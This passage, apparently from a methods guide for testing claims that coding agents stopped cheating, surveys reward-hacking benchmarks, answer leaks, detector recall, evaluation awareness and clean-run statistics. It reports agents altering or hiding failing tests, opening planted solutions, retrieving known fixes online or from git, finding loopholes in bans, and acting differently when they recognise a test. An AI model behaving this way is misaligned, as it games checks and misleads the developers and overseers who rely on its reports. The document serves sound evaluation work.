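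Instructions can also lose their effect over a long session, as McMillan found with rule files. A long test case for a forbidden edit should therefore give the instruction against it once, at the beginning, and put the step that might prompt the edit near the end. Repeating the instruction before each step would turn the case into a series of short tests.

### Tasks that can't be done

Some failures appear only when the agent has no honest way to complete its task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of short programming problems). In some tasks, it changes one expected result, for example by expecting a function to return 3 where the specification requires 2. In others, it keeps the correct test and adds a second one that contradicts it.

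The main instructions told the agent to put the specification first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. A correct program fails the altered tests, so any pass means the agent broke the instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on both the known correct fix and the unchanged project, and discarded any task where either one passed. A tester who writes impossible cases should do the same, because if a task turns out to be possible, the tester would count honest work as a violation.

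GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a looser instruction but 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests by giving the agents a phrase that ended the task and called for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. If a vendor builds such an option into its harness, the tester should leave it switched on, but the tester shouldn't add one that developers won't have in ordinary use.

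#### Whether impossible tasks are too unnatural

Some researchers object that results on impossible tasks are weak evidence about ordinary work. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may treat an obvious contradiction as a mistake in the assignment and repair it openly. Many developers would welcome an agent that corrected a wrong expected result and told them about it. *ImpossibleBench* counts that as a violation because its instructions forbid changing the tests, so its violation rates don't separate open repairs from concealed ones.

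Faulty checks are common. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, lists errors in several well-known benchmarks. One is Humanity's Last Exam, where FutureHouse researchers judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong, even though more than 1,000 experts had helped write it. If benchmarks made with that much care contain so many mistakes, a developer's own tests are likely to contain some too.

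Developers also report the behaviour that impossible tasks are meant to provoke. Al Hasan and Biswas found 13 incidents in which an agent hid an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause. In one, the agent commented out the validation code that was producing errors and left reminders to fix it later.

Impossible cases are therefore worth including to test whether the tool admits that it can't do something, but they don't give a good estimate of how often it cheats. The tester can answer much of the objection by reading the agent's final message and separately counting the repairs it discloses. A realistic conflict, such as a feature that needs a change to a protected file, is also better than an absurd one. Each impossible case should have a solvable twin, so that a tool can't pass by declaring every task impossible.

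### Shortcuts planted by the tester

Another approach is to leave a shortcut in the project and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) did this with 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming and other command-line work. It added a folder containing each task's reference solution and grading tests. Monitoring software recorded every time the agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge what the agent had done.

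Five agents each attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows how often each agent opened the files under four of those sets.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
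| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The figures from runs without a warning are the hardest to interpret. A note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid opening them, so an agent could reasonably treat them as part of the project. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Opening the files after being told not to is much clearer evidence of a violation.

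Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files when the instructions banned the folder by name, but they did so in 12% to 17% of runs when given only a general warning. If a vendor bans a reported shortcut in its system prompt, the agent could therefore pass every replay of that report and still take other shortcuts. The test set needs at least one case where the agent can take a shortcut that the fix doesn't mention.

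Even a specific ban can leave a loophole. In one run, after executing the forbidden files, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction prohibited only reading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning than without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

The agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which supports Thaman's result with newer models. The support is limited because Roth and colleagues compared different tasks, not two versions of the same task. In half of the runs where an agent opened the files, it first did so in the first quarter of the run. Many agents therefore didn't wait until honest work had failed, so a tester shouldn't assume that only a long struggle will trigger the behaviour.

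#### Different openings give different rankings

Roth and colleagues also ran the four models other than Gemini on *ImpossibleBench* and on EvilGenie, another test for reward hacking. The models broke the rules on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, but on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more than the other three and had the lowest rate on *ImpossibleBench*. A vendor could quote the EvilGenie figure accurately and still mislead a reader who assumed it covered reward hacking in general.

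In September 2026, Phan and colleagues compared more recent models on ten kinds of work. In the software engineering tasks, the agent had to fix a bug in a project whose history already contained the fix, and it cheated if it looked for that fix. In the mathematics tasks, the agent had to prove an open conjecture independently, and it cheated if it opened a claimed proof that the researchers had planted.

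| Model | Software engineering | Mathematical research | Average of all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 62% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 92% | 46% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 98% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 82% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 75% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 52% | 75% |

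Three models scored zero for cheating in software engineering, but all three cheated on most of the mathematics tasks. The software engineering column is the most relevant to a claim about a coding tool, but it covers only one way of cheating, and its percentages are consistent with about 20 tasks per model. A tool that cheated on 3% of such tasks would have a better than even chance of completing 20 of them without cheating. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

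Their design rules are useful for writing similar cases. The assignment should make clear that the user expects independent work, and the task should look achievable. The agent may explore the project freely, and noticing a clue doesn't count as cheating. The tester has to define in advance which specific action counts as cheating, such as opening a particular file.

Explicit reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. A test case that includes such a reminder may therefore understate how often the tool cheats for developers who don't write one.

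The tester also needs to know whether the agent found the shortcut, because an agent that never finds it has no chance to fail. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and cheated less often after finding one. The tester can record which trials the agent found the shortcut in and report a failure rate for those trials alone.

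## Making sure a clean result is real

Even a well-chosen test case can give a clean result for the wrong reason. The agent may copy a known answer instead of doing the work, the detector may miss the failure, or the model may behave differently because it recognises a test. A tester has to check for all three before crediting the vendor's fix.

### Fixes the model learned in training

Most coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, so each task already has a published fix. The model may have learned that fix in training, or the agent may find it while working on the task. A tester can stop the agent from searching for the fix but can't remove it from a trained model.

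Either kind of leak can hide a failure. Suppose a tester is counting unrelated edits. The project's maintainers probably changed little beyond what the bug required, so an agent that copies their fix will also make few unrelated edits. The same agent may still make unrelated edits when it has no fix to copy.

The clearest evidence of leaks into training is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that engineers selected from the original benchmark. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, varying its approach to find out what they remembered. In some cases, each of the three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave details of the fix, including the line numbers it changed. Because GPT-5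 could see the fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

The experiment doesn't show how many passes depended on memory, but it suggests that testers should suspect a model has seen the answer when its solution contains a detail that appears nowhere in the request or the project. For example, one task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

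### Fixes the agent finds during the run

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, Cursor, June 2026) measured how often agents look up the answer. An auditor model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Max) on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the solution passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all runs the agent found the fix on the web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's git history.

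Jain then closed both routes. Before each run, the harness replaced the project's history with a single commit, and it restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except to an approved list of package registries.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | SWE-bench Multilingual, open | SWE-bench Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
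| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | Not given | Less than 1 point lower | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The leak inflated the apparent progress between versions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the open environment but by only 6 in the sealed one.

Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks behind the 63% figure without retrieving the fix. If the audited runs passed at the 87.1% rate, about 400 of them succeeded by retrieving it, but sealing the environment reduced the number of passes by only about 100. Some of those passes may have been lost because sealing also blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation.

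Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's models, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Jain plainly reports that Composer had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes the same two leaks, so their existence is well established. Their size is less certain. Jain notes that it depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

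### Unearned passes

In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, extended this kind of audit to 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Their paper, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026), calls a pass unearned if the agent didn't really solve the task. It calls the pass a violation only if the record also shows how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

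In one run, the agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the task required. The benchmark passed the run anyway, so the pass was unearned, but putting the tests in the wrong file wasn't a violation. In another run, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the answer. The agent invented a constant that happened to produce a result starting with those characters, which was a violation.

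The right count depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards institute, defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. That definition is right for a claim about ability, because an unearned pass is not evidence of ability even if the agent did not intend to cheat. For a claim that an agent no longer cheats, the number of violations is the better measure.

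Luo and colleagues compared successive models from each company on SWE-bench Pro, using only tasks that every model in a comparison had passed. The newest models are an exception and have their own smaller sets of tasks.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
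| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The zero for GPT-6 Astra could reflect a real fix or fewer chances to cheat. Luo and colleagues took these runs from existing records and didn't equalise access to project history or the internet, so GPT-6 Astra may have had less access than GPT-5.6 Sol. For this reason, they don't credit the fall to better alignment. A tester could settle the question by running both models in the same open environment, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the positive control.

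The evidence for Fable 5.1 is slightly stronger, because the fall also appears when both models are compared on the same tasks. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and 12 of those 13 were tasks where Fable 5 had cheated. A model that stops cheating can therefore look less capable on a leaderboard.

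#### Checking that the seal works

Closing one route to the answer may leave another open. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the git command that an agent had used to read a protected commit, and the command failed when they replayed it. But the environment still held a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed the copy, none of the next attempts reached the protected material, and one solved the task honestly. A tester should therefore replay the known shortcut, run the agent again to see whether it finds another, and confirm that an honest solution can still pass.

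CAIS moves the original commit history to a hidden folder and blocks five GitHub addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other ways around these restrictions. An agent that searches the whole disk might find the folder, so deleting the later history is safer. For its *SWE-bench Verified* runs, the research group Epoch AI removes every commit made after the bug report and allows no network access.

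Sealing the test environment can stop an agent from passing with a leaked answer, but the agent may still look for one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on new problems in an environment where the answer couldn't leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover it. If the vendor claims that the agent no longer looks for answers, the tester has to check the command log and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

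### The state of SWE-bench

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. By then, the leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

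SWE-bench Verified had flawed tasks as well as leaks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit focused on tasks that models found hard, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, were seriously flawed.

Faulty tests can wrongly fail a tool or wrongly pass it. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution without a function of that name fails, so a tool could look broken even after the vendor had fixed it. Other tests check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers identified inadequate checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in an automated review supervised by a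 researcher.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't simply drop the broken ones. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge memorisation in footnotes to their release announcements but still report the scores. He proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including the results of manual review, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

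A SWE-bench score can still help a tester compare two versions of a tool in the same sealed environment, because the same faulty tests grade both, though the newer version may have memorised more of the answers. The score is poor evidence of how often the tool will succeed on a team's own code.

Some newer benchmarks use private code. The tasks in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) come from codebases that Specific Labs licensed from other businesses, and the solutions are not on the public internet. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest solve rate, 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so its 640 runs show more about how consistently the tools handle those tasks than about how they handle private code in general.

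### What each kind of detector misses

A test without leaks can still undercount failures if the detector misses some. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several detectors on the same work. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained most of the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could therefore cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or changing the tests.

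The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem. A script checked for changes to the test files, and model judges read the problem and the final program. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

| Detector | What it found | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Script that watches the test files | One forbidden edit to the test script | It can't detect answers written into the program, and it also flagged five harmless deletions after the tests had passed |
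| Held-out tests | 14 programs that passed only the visible tests, of which 7 were cheating | Four of the others were honest attempts, and three faulty Claude Code programs passed every test |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 known cases of cheating by Codex and Claude Code | It raised three false alarms on 308 programs |
| Human reviewers | A verdict on each flagged case | They only spot-checked the programs that no detector had flagged |

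Three of the 14 programs in the second row used rough rules that happened to fit the visible tests, such as printing 0 for every large input. Gabor and colleagues count this as undesirable but not outright cheating. The three faulty programs that passed every test also used such rules, and the held-out tests were too weak to expose them. Held-out tests are therefore useful for checking a vendor's claim that the code works, but passing them doesn't prove that the agent solved the problem properly.

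As a judge, GPT-5 missed no known cheating on the 145 clearly worded problems. Its two misses were on problems with a wrong expected answer. It didn't see the tests, so it took programs written to match the wrong answer for honest mistakes. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases, but this conclusion rests on 12 examples, and the count would leave out cheating in any program that no detector flagged. They also expect cheating to be harder to detect in large projects than in contest problems.

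The best detector depends on the failure. For a forbidden edit, a script that compares the files before and after is easy to run and almost certain to be right. Such a script can't decide whether an agent described its work honestly, so that check needs a judge model or a person.

#### Records from outside the conversation

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector that read only the transcript with one that also had records from the test infrastructure, such as what the agent had changed and what the grader had read. On 456 runs labelled by people, the transcript-only detector was right about whether the agent had cheated 36% of the time, compared with 96% for the detector that also had the infrastructure records.

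In one task, agents had to match records that referred to the same customer or business. One agent built a working method from the supplied files, while another found the project online, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks, so a tester couldn't tell from the score alone which agent had solved the task. A tester who also logs network requests can tell these runs apart, even when the agent leaves the download out of its report.

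### Measuring recall with planted failures

A tester can measure a detector's recall by planting a known number of failures. Suppose the vendor claims that its agent no longer reports untested code as tested. The tester collects 60 transcripts in which the agent ran the tests and reported the results truthfully. In 30 of them, the tester deletes the test command and its output but leaves the agent's report unchanged, which makes the report false. The detector then judges all 60 in random order.

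If the detector flags 24 of the 30 altered transcripts, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 3 of the 30 unaltered ones, its false-alarm rate is 10%. Without the unaltered transcripts, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, did this on a larger scale. They had Claude Code write realistic transcripts with and without cheating, and three software engineers checked the results. The final set had 517 transcripts, 249 of them clean. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% on a combined measure of precision and recall when judging transcripts one at a time, and 63% when judging them in groups. Comparing several runs apparently makes the unusual one easier to spot.

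A detector's recall on planted failures probably overestimates its recall on real ones, because planted failures tend to be easier to find, as they were in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audit. The tester can check this by reading a random sample of the runs that the detector passed, preferably from the old version, where failures are common. If the tester reads 50 of 500 passed runs and finds one missed failure, the detector has probably missed about ten in total, though a count of one makes that a very rough estimate. The tester also has to raise the upper bound on the failure rate from a clean set of trials to allow for failures the detector would miss.

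#### False alarms when failures are rare

Judges given the same instructions can differ considerably in how much cheating they catch. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), three models judged the same 1,577 labelled coding answers. Qwen3 235B found 67% of the cheating with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and Kimi K2.5 found 87% with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

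These error rates matter a great deal when failures are rare, even though they sound low. Suppose a tool fails in 10 of 1,000 trials. A judge as accurate as Kimi K2.5 would flag about 9 of those failures, along with about 47 of the 990 clean trials. If the vendor then fixed the failure completely, the judge would still flag about 47 trials in 1,000, and a tester who trusted the raw count would wrongly reject the vendor's claim.

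Checking every alarm a second time removes many of the false ones. *FrogNano* (2026), a project to train a small coding agent, first used simple rules to flag suspicious runs on SWE-bench Verified. A model judge then reviewed the flagged runs, with a warning in its instructions that most flags were false positives. Reviewing only flagged runs costs less than reviewing them all, but the judge can't catch failures that the rules missed, so the combined recall can't be higher than that of the rules.

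Two judges that agree may both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH*, two models judged the runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. People then labelled a small set of cases chosen mainly for their difficulty. The models agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but they matched the human label on only 18 of those 23. Human labels aren't perfect either. Two people who checked a sample of the model judges' verdicts in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) agreed with each other 93% of the time.

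### Hiding the version from reviewers

Reviewers who know which version produced a run may judge it by what they expect. Someone who believes the vendor's announcement may excuse a doubtful case in the new version but count the same behaviour as a failure in the old one, and a sceptic may do the opposite.

To hide the version from reviewers, the tester can remove model names, version numbers and dates from the records, mix the old and new runs together, and have each reviewer judge some of both. For an add-on such as a rule file, the tester also has to remove the text of the rules. Some clues may remain, such as a new model's habit of writing longer reports. The tester can check for this by asking reviewers to guess the version after they give their verdicts. If they are right much more than half the time, the tester hasn't hidden the version.

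Giving each reviewer both versions matters even if nobody is biased. Two researchers on Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs and disagreed in five of them about whether the pass was legitimate. In all five, the same person was harsher. If that person had reviewed only the old version and the other only the new one, the new version would have looked better even if the tool hadn't changed.

Reviewers should also reach a verdict before they see anyone else's. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own opinions before reading the automated analysis, which makes their agreement with it more convincing.

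### Tests that the model recognises

In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (July 2026), Ehrenberg reported how often models showed signs of recognising that they were being tested on a benchmark run by the AI data company Snorkel. Across 50 tasks, Fable 5 did so in 49.0% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8, 6.0% for Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

To find these signs, people first read a sample of runs and collected remarks that implied awareness of being tested, along with some that only appeared to. A model then used these examples to check every trial. Opus 4.8 gave a clear example when it wrote, "This is a benchmark task with an intentionally introduced bug." One of Ehrenberg's examples from Fable 5 is less clear. Fable 5 noted that the task seemed to match a change in the public project Immich and suggested looking at the original code, which an agent might also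 do while helping an Immich developer.

These signs don't prove that awareness changed the result. A model that shows none of them may still have been aware, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and some vendors hide most of a model's reasoning. The low figure for GPT-5.5 may partly reflect how little of its reasoning Snorkel could read.

The effect of knowing it is being tested on a model's behaviour also varies. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed signs of this awareness and 39% of those where it didn't. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, decided that it was probably expected to carry out a hazardous pour, and did so.

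Other studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the models' answers.

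In Snorkel's trials, awareness of being tested tended to accompany attempts to find an existing solution. But in peralice's test of Fable 5.2, telling the model that it was in a benchmark greatly reduced cheating. So testers can't assume that awareness always makes a tool look better. They can check directly by running the same case with and without an obvious clue that it is a test, as peralice did, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the result with the clue is weak evidence of how the tool behaves in ordinary use.

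Snorkel responded by limiting internet access to approved sites and reporting scores only for the 88 tasks, out of 100, on which no agent had cheated successfully. This makes the scores a better measure of ability. But the 12 excluded tasks are the most useful for testing a claim that the agent has stopped cheating, because they are known to have shortcuts that work.

### Using real work as the test

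Sealing an environment against leaks can make it easier to recognise as a test, because few real projects have a single commit and no internet access. Small inconsistencies can also reveal the test. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq using the copy installed on the machine. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

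Testing on real work avoids many of these clues. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply, and having a new model write its own. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all the tasks from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks. The replayed conversations contained few clues it could use, though a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it during ordinary work.

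OpenAI also tried the method on coding agents, using 120,000 sessions from its own employees. Repeating an agent's commands on live systems could do damage, so another model simulated the result of each command. That model had a copy of the project and a database of earlier commands and their results. With these, an automated judge could hardly tell the replays from real sessions.

A realistic replay can still give a badly wrong estimate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but found 35.2 after release. From the forecast alone, OpenAI might have thought the behaviour had almost disappeared. Most of the researchers' other forecasts were much closer, and they attribute this error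 mainly to differences between the replay and the real product. The method also regenerates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how an early mistake would affect the rest of a long conversation.

A team can do something similar on a small scale by replaying its own past requests in their original wording, with the tools its developers normally use. For each request, it should keep the project's history up to the date of the request and remove everything after that date, including copies the agent could reach online. Because the fixes were never public, the agent can keep its access to the rest of the internet, which makes the test much closer to normal use.

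## How many clean runs support a claim of zero

A tool that still fails occasionally can pass a short test, so even a genuine clean result leaves some nonzero failure rates possible. The highest of these is the upper bound, which depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The upper bound after a clean test

Suppose a tool fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

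(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A tool with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state the bound with 95% confidence. When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p.

| Clean trials | Upper bound | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
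| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many clean runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a tester would need about three billion clean runs to bound the failure rate at one in a billion.

The shortcut is known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 for doctors, who face the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to surgeons' published series of keyhole operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that cost a limb or a life, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the series.

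The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the claim covers, and that the detector finds every failure. The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance and report all of them. If a test breaks any of these conditions, the real bound is usually higher.

The error bars in most model evaluations don't work for a clean result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the standard source on the subject, calculates them from the standard error, which for a failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. With no observed failures, p and the standard error are both zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the method is also unreliable for other small samples. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true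 value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated belief about the rate and updates it with the results. If the tester starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the Bayesian bound after n clean trials is about 3/(n + 1), so the choice between these two methods hardly matters for a clean test.

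### How often a faulty tool passes

The same formula gives the chance that a tool with a known failure rate passes a test of a given length.

| True failure rate | Passes 3 trials | Passes 30 trials | Passes 299 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 5% | 86% | 21% | Almost never |
| 1% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

A tool that fails one time in five has about an even chance of passing three trials, but would almost certainly fail at least once in 30. A tool that fails one time in a hundred would probably still pass all 30.

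Well-known safety tests have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand. That model would pass StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, 73% of the time. Even the largest set in that review, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to bring its chance of passing below 5%.

### A large reduction in three trials

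Three trials can support a claim of a large reduction, though not of elimination. In Curtail's test, Muse Wonder's unintended changes fell from 3.67 per trial to none in three trials with ReGrade.

One trial can contain several unintended changes, so each result is a count rather than a pass or a failure. The usual model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes the changes occur independently at a constant average rate. If the average is m per trial, the chance of seeing none in three trials is e^(−3m). This equals 5% when m is about 1, so the upper bound is about one unintended change per trial.

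That is well below 3.67 but far from zero. If trials averaged one change each, 63% of them would contain at least one.

The baseline of 3.67 is uncertain too. It comes from 11 changes in three trials, and a true average anywhere from about 1.8 to 6.6 per trial could plausibly produce that many. The tester can allow for this by considering how the 11 changes would divide between the two arms. If ReGrade reduced the rate to a fraction r of its former level, each change would have a 1/(1 + r) chance of falling in the unaided arm. All 11 fell there, and the chance of that drops to 5% as r rises to 0.31, so the data support a reduction of at least 69%. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* similarly concludes that in clinical trials, no events in one group and a moderate number in the other are clear evidence of an effect.

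The 69% figure assumes the changes are independent, and they may not be. An agent could make four bad edits because of a single misunderstanding of the program. Comparing whole trials avoids this assumption but leaves much less data. The strongest possible result is three bad trials against three clean ones, and a split that extreme, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in ten. The evidence of a reduction for Muse Wonder alone is therefore good but not conclusive. It is more convincing alongside the results for models that had 18 to 30 trials per arm, although all of them worked on the same task.

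### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version fails in 5 of 100 trials and the new version fails in none of 100. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the versions were equally good and the five failures were spread at random over the 200 trials. All five would fall in the old version's half about 3% of the time, and in the new version's half another 3%. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. With six failures against none, it would be about 0.03.

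Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples. On the same results, their Bayesian method gives a probability of about 98.6% that the new version has the lower failure rate. That is good evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show that the failure is gone, because 100 clean trials still leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

Running both versions on the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because subtracting one result from the other on each task removes much of the variation caused by tasks that are hard for both. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third. Pairing helps less when failures are rare. If the old version fails on five tasks that the new version passes, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is again about 0.06.

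Running a benchmark once on each version is a poor way to compare them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's output did not remove the variation. An announced improvement of two or three points could therefore be luck. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which describes the same experiment, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs per task, and a one-point gain about 36.

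The size of this variation depends on the work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks and found that in 42% of the configurations, rerunning an agent with the same settings changed whether it finished at all. Those agents used open models and had at most 20 minutes, so the figure may not apply to a leading coding tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to measure the variation in their own tests before treating a small difference as an improvement.

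### Choosing the number of trials beforehand

To support a claim of zero failures, the tester chooses the highest failure rate the team could accept and divides 3 by it to get the number of clean trials needed. A limit of 5% requires about 60 clean trials, and a limit of 1% requires about 300. The exact formula gives 59 and 299.

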